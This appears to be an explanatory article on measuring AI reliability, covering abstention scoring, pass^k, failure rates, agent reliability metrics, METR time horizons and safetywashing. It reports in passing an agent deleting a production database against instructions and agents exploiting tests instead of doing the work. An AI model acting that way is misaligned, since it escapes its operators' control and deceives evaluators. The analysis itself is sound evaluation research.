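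The oracle's success shows that an external check can be sufficient, but not that one is necessary. Kalai and colleagues' data also count against the claim that models can't tell when to abstain. In their own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions when free to abstain, and got 43% of those right. When instructed to guess if unsure, it answered nearly all of them, but its overall accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its original answers stayed about as accurate, it got only about 9% of the additional questions right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

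*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A narrower criticism is that nobody knows how much of the problem better scoring would solve. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate their effects experimentally. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* supports new scoring rules but says they can't replace training for honesty.

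Companies also have commercial reasons to let models guess. In an essay on ScienceAlert, Xing argues that users want confident answers and that working out whether an answer is certain enough will always take more computation than guessing. The check in the SimpleQA experiment, for example, needs two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary reply needs one answer. A company might therefore leave out such a check even if every leaderboard rewarded it.

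### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model may complete a task on one run and fail at it on the next. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$, two measures describe what happens over $k$ independent runs, averaged across tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{mean}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \text{mean}\big[p_i^k\big]$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used it for programming, which it suits because automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works. An attack success rate over many tries has the same formula. Pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) proposed it for customer service, where a system has to get the same kind of request right every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench's simulated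 airline and shop tasks to study agents.

Suppose one model always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 90% chance of solving any task on any run. Both have an average accuracy of 90%. Over five runs:

| Model | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 99.999% | 59% |

The first model is easier to work with if users can learn which tasks it fails on, but the second is better if they can recognise a failure and try again.

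Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds on $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the *τ-bench* estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10 = 0.60. A simpler estimate, $(c/n)^k$, gives 0.64 and is too high on average when $k$ is more than 1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives both formulas for a benchmark of 507 business tasks. It ran each task 20 times, which makes the two estimates closer.

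The gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently can be large in current systems. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks in one group (54%) at least once in three attempts, but only 15 (31%) on all three. On another group of 18 tasks, the gap was zero because the model never succeeded, so a small gap indicates reliability only if the success rate is also high.

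Repeated runs can also reveal failures that accuracy doesn't measure. In July 2026, *Beyond accuracy* reported on three runs each of twelve models used to automate medical assessment. Several models made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. A model that completes two runs perfectly and fails the third has 100% accuracy on completed runs but a task success rate of 67%. The study also cites a re-evaluation in which 83% of single-run leaderboards ordered at least one pair of models differently from the three-run majority.

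However, a consistent answer can still be wrong. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in September 2026, found accuracy near the maximum, but different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Rerunning a model or asking a second one would not have caught those errors.

### Failures per mile, hour or task

Engineers usually measure reliability over a period of use. If $T$ is the time until the first failure, the reliability function is the probability of getting past time $t$ without one:

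$$R(t) = P(T > t)$$

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, then $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ can be clock time or another measure of use. Pan and colleagues suggest miles for cars, and hours of work or tool calls for AI agents. They use "exposure" as the general term for the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred.

Their data on self-driving tests in California show why exposure matters. The last column shows the constant-rate formula applied to their figures for disengagements, the times when a car left autonomous mode.

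| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Chance of 1,000 miles without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 92% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 89% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 80% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 55% |

Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox about 98,000. The percentages are rough because disengagements at both Pony AI and Waymo varied more than a constant rate would produce, and because some companies may have driven on harder roads than others.

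Most records of AI failures don't include how much the systems were used. Pan and colleagues mention a report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently from AI, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Such cases show how systems fail, but they can't show how often, because nobody recorded how many reports or conversations went well. Ten incidents would be a serious problem in 1,000 tasks but might be acceptable in 10 million. Trends in incident counts can also mislead. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third.

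A report that a system had no failures should also state how many tasks it was tested on. If a system completes 1,000 independent tasks without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a system with that rate would complete 1,000 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. At 100,000 tasks a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean an average of 300 failures.

Pass^k can't replace $R(t)$ because it measures repeated attempts at one task under the same conditions, whereas a deployed system's tasks, documents and software tools change over time. Pan and colleagues treat a model update as a repair and compare the failure rates before and after it.

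### Can one score sum up reliability?

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) combines five measures in a weighted average: ordinary accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attack, calibration, and the ability to recognise inputs unlike the training data. The researchers tested more than 500 models on wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue images. Once they allowed for the effects of different training methods, the five measures had very little correlation with each other. Some methods, however, such as adapting a large pretrained model, improved all five.

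Low correlation between the properties is a reason to measure each one, but it makes their average harder to interpret. A classifier with good calibration and poor resistance to attack can get the same average as one with the opposite profile. The two would suit different jobs, and whether they score the same depends on the weights the researchers chose.

### Did larger models become less reliable?

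The weight given to each kind of failure also matters for a well-known finding in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies several families of language models as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. It examines whether models fail on the questions people find hard, how often they avoid answering, and whether rewording a question changes the result.

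The models generally did better on questions that people found easy. But even the larger models had no range of easy questions on which users could trust every answer. Later models avoided questions less often than earlier ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Answers became more stable when questions were reworded, though not at every level of difficulty.

In a simplified example, an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 40. A new model answers them all, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The new model has higher accuracy but makes twice as many errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, both models score 20. The new model scores higher than the old one if a wrong answer loses less than 1 point, and lower if it loses more. It is therefore fair to call the new model less reliable for uses where wrong answers are especially harmful,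 but not for every use.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and the decline in avoidance has not continued in every newer model. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abstain more often on SimpleQA, which suggests that avoidance depends on training as well as size. Errors on easy questions may also have become rarer in some fields. In the medical genetics study, errors were concentrated in questions on probabilistic reasoning or changing scientific knowledge, although that was a narrow multiple-choice test. Recent evidence better supports the concern about plausible wrong answers, since all four leading models tested in February 2026 answered too often when the prompt told them that errors had serious consequences.

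## Are AI agents becoming more reliable as they become more capable?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or acting on other systems such as an airline's booking database. Agents now complete more tasks, and much longer ones, than they did two years ago. Whether they have become more reliable is less clear, because research groups measure reliability differently. A team at Princeton University scores how steadily agents behave and reports only small improvements since 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before an agent's chance of success falls to a chosen level, and reports that this length has grown rapidly even when the level is 80%.

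### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., ICML 2026) opens with failures that an accuracy score would not reveal, such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database despite instructions not to. The Princeton team took four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is more reliable.

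| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds when tools fail |
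| | Environment | Accuracy holds when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Both of the above, in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
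| | Harm severity | Violations are minor when they happen |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate requirement because the worst violations are rare. If an agent behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%, including safety in the average would barely lower its score.

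Their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a minor one in 4%. A company deciding whether an agent may issue refunds should look at compliance and harm severity separately.

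### How the tests worked

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second is a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and passes only if the booking database ends up in the right state.

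Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of hurried users, for example "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?";
- a program changed formats and names in the data, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM";
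- another program gave each call to a tool a 0.2 probability of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the records and judged which rules the agent had broken and how badly, so the accuracy of the safety scores is limited by the judgment of an older model.

The fault test was probably gentler than its fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing program retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it passes an error to the agent. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so an agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105). The accompanying text describes the agent as making the retries, in which case it would see errors more often.

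### What improved and what didn't

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the period. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Safety and calibration improved most clearly. Recent models broke rules much less often than older ones, although charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Older models tended to be confident in wrong answers, while newer ones, especially Claude models, stated confidence closer to their actual success rate. On τ-bench, though, agents were still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did somewhat better.

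Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and worsened there in some of the latest models. Those models' average confidence has become more accurate, but their confidence has not become a better guide to which answers are wrong. Discrimination on τ-bench was also very low to begin with. For most models, keeping only the tasks with high confidence raised accuracy no more than keeping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

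Outcome consistency was low for every model, so an agent that solved a task once often failed it on another run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, particularly on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Temperature settings may also have contributed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they probably ran with more randomness. Four of the seven newest models are reasoning models, compared with two of the eight older ones.

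Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to changed formats. Scores were lower for robustness to rewording, mainly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search. Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions are possible. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than changes in phrasing, but this is less surprising if only 2% of the agents' calls produced errors.

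### When the answer key is wrong

The team used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. Removing the flawed tasks raised accuracy scores for all the agents and safety scores for almost all. Calibration improved most, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

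Errors in the answer key can make an agent look overconfident, and repeated runs don't expose them. Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks on every run, always with 95% confidence, but the key is wrong for ten of them. Its measured accuracy is 80%, so it appears overconfident by 15 points. Without those ten tasks, its accuracy is 100% and it is underconfident by 5 points. Its outcome consistency is 1 in both cases, because the same ten tasks are marked as failures on every run. If rewording the tasks has no effect, its robustness ratio is also the same in both cases, since 80/80 equals 100/100.

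The clean set has only 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models on τ-bench mean little.

### What does "lagging" mean?

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the metrics respond when an agent gets better. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs of a task, the variance of its results is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. Outcome consistency compares the two:

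$$C = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

Outside readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint's version of this calculation, and the final version corrects it. Four successes in five runs give a consistency score of (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures in five give 1, the same as five successes. The researchers designed the score this way to separate consistency from capability, but as a result an agent's score can fall when the agent improves.

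Suppose an old agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest. A new agent still solves those 40 every time and solves each of the other 60 in four runs out of five. Accuracy rises from 40% to 88%, and the new agent does no worse on any task, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.36 ≈ 0.62.

As in the road-sign example, the robustness metrics divide accuracy after a change by accuracy before it. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when tasks are reworded scores 0.9, and so does an agent whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%. Rewording costs the first agent eight tasks in every hundred and the second agent two, so the score can stay the same as agents become more capable even though rewording causes more failures.

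The Brier score has the opposite problem, because it can improve with accuracy alone. An agent that knows its average success rate and states it for every task scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on this metric if it succeeds half the time and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, though it is no better at identifying which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions as independent of raw capability, but the one measured by the Brier score depends on it.

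The weighting of the metrics also affects the overall score. Each of the three robustness metrics makes up a ninth of it, and two are already near their maximum, so about 22% of the score has little room to rise. Outcome consistency, which is probably the closest to what a customer would call reliability, also makes up a ninth, the same as consistency of cost.

This average has risen more slowly than accuracy, but the two are in different units, and the slower rise doesn't mean that users have gained little. The individual results are better evidence. Discrimination doesn't rise or fall automatically with accuracy, so its stagnation on GAIA is a real weakness. Low outcome consistency in the newest models also matters to anyone who needs a task done right every time.

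### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers need to look beyond accuracy as long as agents make mistakes. They accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. But they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably stay that way because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Accuracy alone can't show whether an imperfect agent always fails on the same tasks, in which case its developers could fix those failures or avoid those tasks.

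The formula shows roughly the accuracy at which the objection starts to hold. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so an agent with average accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless, and an agent that varies its route may find a better one. The Princeton team replies that users can reweight the metrics or drop some of them. This is sensible, but it means there is no single trend in reliability, since a company that ignores the order of an agent's actions will measure a different trend from a company that must audit them. The team also says that how reliable an agent needs to be depends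 on how independently it works. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable working on its own.

Engineers define reliability as failure-free operation over a stated period. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet be applied to agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure and nobody can list all the requests and web pages an agent will encounter. They offer their twelve metrics as a working substitute. Pan and colleagues are more confident that the established methods will carry over to agents. They would also count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, which none of the twelve metrics measures directly.

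### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by its length, meaning the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. It defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, though it relies on estimates for some tasks. Agents then attempt each task six times.

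METR fits a curve to the results. In its standard form, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success requires $(t/h)^\beta = 1/4$, so the 80% horizon is $h / 4^{1/\beta}$.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. This eightfold gap corresponds to β = 2/3. Extrapolating the same curve gives a 90% horizon of 27 minutes and a 99% horizon of 44 seconds, so a 12-hour 50% horizon implies little about work that has to succeed almost every time. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks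 could ruin the result.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, a task with mixed results over six runs scores at most 0.44, so GPT-5's outcome consistency on these tasks would be between 0.67 and 0.81. Much of the uncertainty in a time horizon is about which tasks an agent can do, and less is about whether the agent will repeat a success.

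### The latest horizons and the doubts about them

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured how long people took for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. It later marked every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

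*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

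Some of the successes behind these figures came from agents exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs initially scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours for this reason. METR corrects the scores when it finds such cases, but it can miss some.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This affects comparisons of the 50% and 80% horizons, because a small gain in success rates can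 move the 80% horizon across most of the 2-to-30-minute range while the 50% horizon is in a range where difficulty rises faster.

The most serious doubt is whether the results carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with full instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research tasks, agents completed without help 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, not a working week. Results also varied widely by task, with agents succeeding on 79% of checks on training runs but failing on 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at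 real work?* (2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index.

Naam (2026) tries to quantify the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam converts the best models' scores on Epoch's index into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. Much of that ratio seems to come from the conversion. If METR's own estimate of 1.5 hours in March had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached between 4 and 5 hours by September, still more than 20 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining difference may be due to tasks that nobody could finish as written, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of real tasks are like that, no agent can reach 80% success at any length.

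METR has begun to test work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

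### Do the two approaches agree?

These results agree more than their headlines suggest. METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, so the 80% horizon is growing quickly but not closing the eightfold gap. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would need three doublings, or about 11 months, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks where they now succeed half the time. In this sense, reliability lags capability by a roughly constant delay.

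Agents become more reliable on any fixed task, but they take much longer to reach high reliability than to achieve their first successes. On METR's curve, with β at 2/3, raising the success rate on 1.5-hour tasks from 80% to 99% would take about seven doublings of the time horizon, or a little over two years at the current pace.

The slow progress in the Princeton scores fits this pattern. As an agent's chance of solving a task rises from 2% to 50% and then to 98%, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 0.92 to 0 and then returns to 0.92. On a benchmark with tasks at every stage of this rise, accuracy can increase quickly while consistency barely changes, even though every task is getting easier for the agent.

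It is less certain that the delay is constant. The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model, a ratio of 4.6, and 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 5.5. The estimate for early 2026 has a ratio of 8. The gap may be starting to widen, but METR changed its tasks in between, and its range for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 61 hours. Naam argues that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, agents will keep finishing longer test tasks, but the work people can safely leave to them will grow much more slowly.

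## Do these measures capture anything beyond general capability?

Agents that become more capable also fail less often on any fixed task, so their reliability scores can rise even if nobody has worked on reliability. Other measures have the same problem. Suppose a company's new model resists 70% of a set of attacks, up from 60% for the old one, but is also ten points better at mathematics, medicine and law. The robustness score alone doesn't show whether the company specifically improved robustness. For distribution shift, effective robustness addresses this by taking a model's accuracy on the shifted data and subtracting the accuracy predicted from its ordinary test score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks a much wider range of safety benchmarks for the same problem. The title refers to presenting general improvement as progress on safety.

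### How the test for safetywashing works

Ren and colleagues compared each safety benchmark with a single capability score, which they calculated from the models' results on other tests:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
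2. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.
3. They calculated the table's first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is a model's capability score.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

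If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight, the capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

The agreement between rankings is Spearman's correlation. For $n$ models without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark, the squared differences between their ranks add up to 4, and Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.40 low, and pairs of capability benchmarks in their data averaged 0.68.

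The method depends on there being one dominant component, which in this case accounted for 71% of the variation between chat models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a similar factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It is less clear what the component represents, but Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it is largely a proxy for model size. Ren and colleagues' data fit this, since capability scores for base models, which haven't yet had chat training, had a 0.97 correlation with training compute. A safety benchmark that correlates with the component may therefore be measuring scale more than any particular skill.

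### Which scores followed capability?

The table shows the main results for robustness and calibration. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher always means safer. They used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score for image classifiers, and accuracy on the same test for calibration.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 0.82 |
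| AdvGLUE: typos and changed words | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++: stronger word changes | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients (GCG) | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet photographs | −0.42 |
| Calibration by Brier score, language / images | 0.96 / 0.99 |
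| Calibration by root mean squared error, language / images | 0.20 / 0.15 |

Scores on fixed sets of hard inputs mostly rose with general capability, but scores on attacks that try to make a model comply with a harmful request, or that search for the worst change to a picture, did not. The changed words in AdvGLUE evidently added little, because scores on the ordinary questions it is based on already had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. The jailbreak results are weaker evidence of a negative relation than they appear, because with 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39 one time in 20.

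The two calibration metrics differ because the Brier score has two parts. If $c$ is a stated confidence and $a_c$ is the accuracy of answers given with that confidence,

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]$$

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so the score can improve with accuracy alone, as it does for agents. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on one model but consider it highly misleading for comparing models.

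TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with general capability. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's opinion, had a correlation of −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Scores for lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons had a correlation of −0.88. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 on this kind of measure because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. About half of the benchmarks in the correlation study followed capability closely. That study did not cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

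### A correlated measure can still matter

A hospital that buys a classifier cares how often it fails, regardless of what made failures rarer. Ren and colleagues were instead asking where safety researchers should spend their effort. In their view, a property that improves with capability will probably improve anyway, so researchers should work on properties that won't. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a discussion of the paper, limits this argument to benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores and excludes diagnostic ones, which check whether a model has reached a threshold.

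A high correlation with capability isn't enough to dismiss a problem, even when setting research priorities, because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, resist 10%, 12%, 14%, 15% and 18% of attacks, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the most capable model still fails against 82% of attacks. A commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested also reporting how much the scores vary between models, and adamk agreed that this was a more natural way to put the point. If scores change little as capability grows, a method aimed at the property can still produce a clearly larger gain.

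### Do the correlations hold for other models?

Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI development more than they describe the benchmarks. Developers have applied more safety research to newer models, which are also more capable, and this alone could produce a correlation. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for weapons knowledge could turn positive. A benchmark's designer could also lower its correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training. adamk replied that the team doesn't claim its correlations will persist, and recommended calculating them within one class of models. TruthfulQA had seemed less tied to scale when models were weaker, according to the discussion.

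Later work shows that such figures can change greatly as more models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model recognised correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. Recognising safe records also seemed to conflict with refusing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

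Evidence from newer models is mixed on whether more capable models are more robust. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public competition to attack agents, found minimal or no consistent relation between the two. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports a clear relation in a shopping test that steers agents away from the best purchase. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. Even so, the models' robustness lagged behind their ability to make the same decisions without the steering.

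*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary faults in what agents are told. The researchers removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors in users' requests, procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions. Ten recent models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work such as law and banking, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of software tool use. The figures below are scores, with the relative loss in brackets.

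| Model | Professional work | Software tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |

More capable models tended to lose less of their score after the changes, but with ten models the trend wasn't statistically significant on either benchmark. The two DeepSeek models differ by one point on a general capability index, yet one lost ten times as much as the other on professional work. The models' rankings by relative loss on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. Robustness of this kind therefore isn't just general capability, but it doesn't look like a single general trait either. The model that loses the smallest share of its score doesn't necessarily score highest. Kimi-K3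 lost the smallest share on professional work, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored about twice as high after the changes.

### Five measures and one score

The five measures in Corso's combined reliability score were largely independent of one another. Some training methods raise several of them at once, which would make the measures look related. To remove this effect, Corso's team sorted its image classifiers into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average before calculating correlations.

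For most pairs, one measure accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the other. Their correlation was therefore weaker than about 0.45, whether positive or negative, so they could still be modestly related. Calibration and robustness to shift rose together on all three datasets, and more accurate classifiers were slightly less robust to attack.

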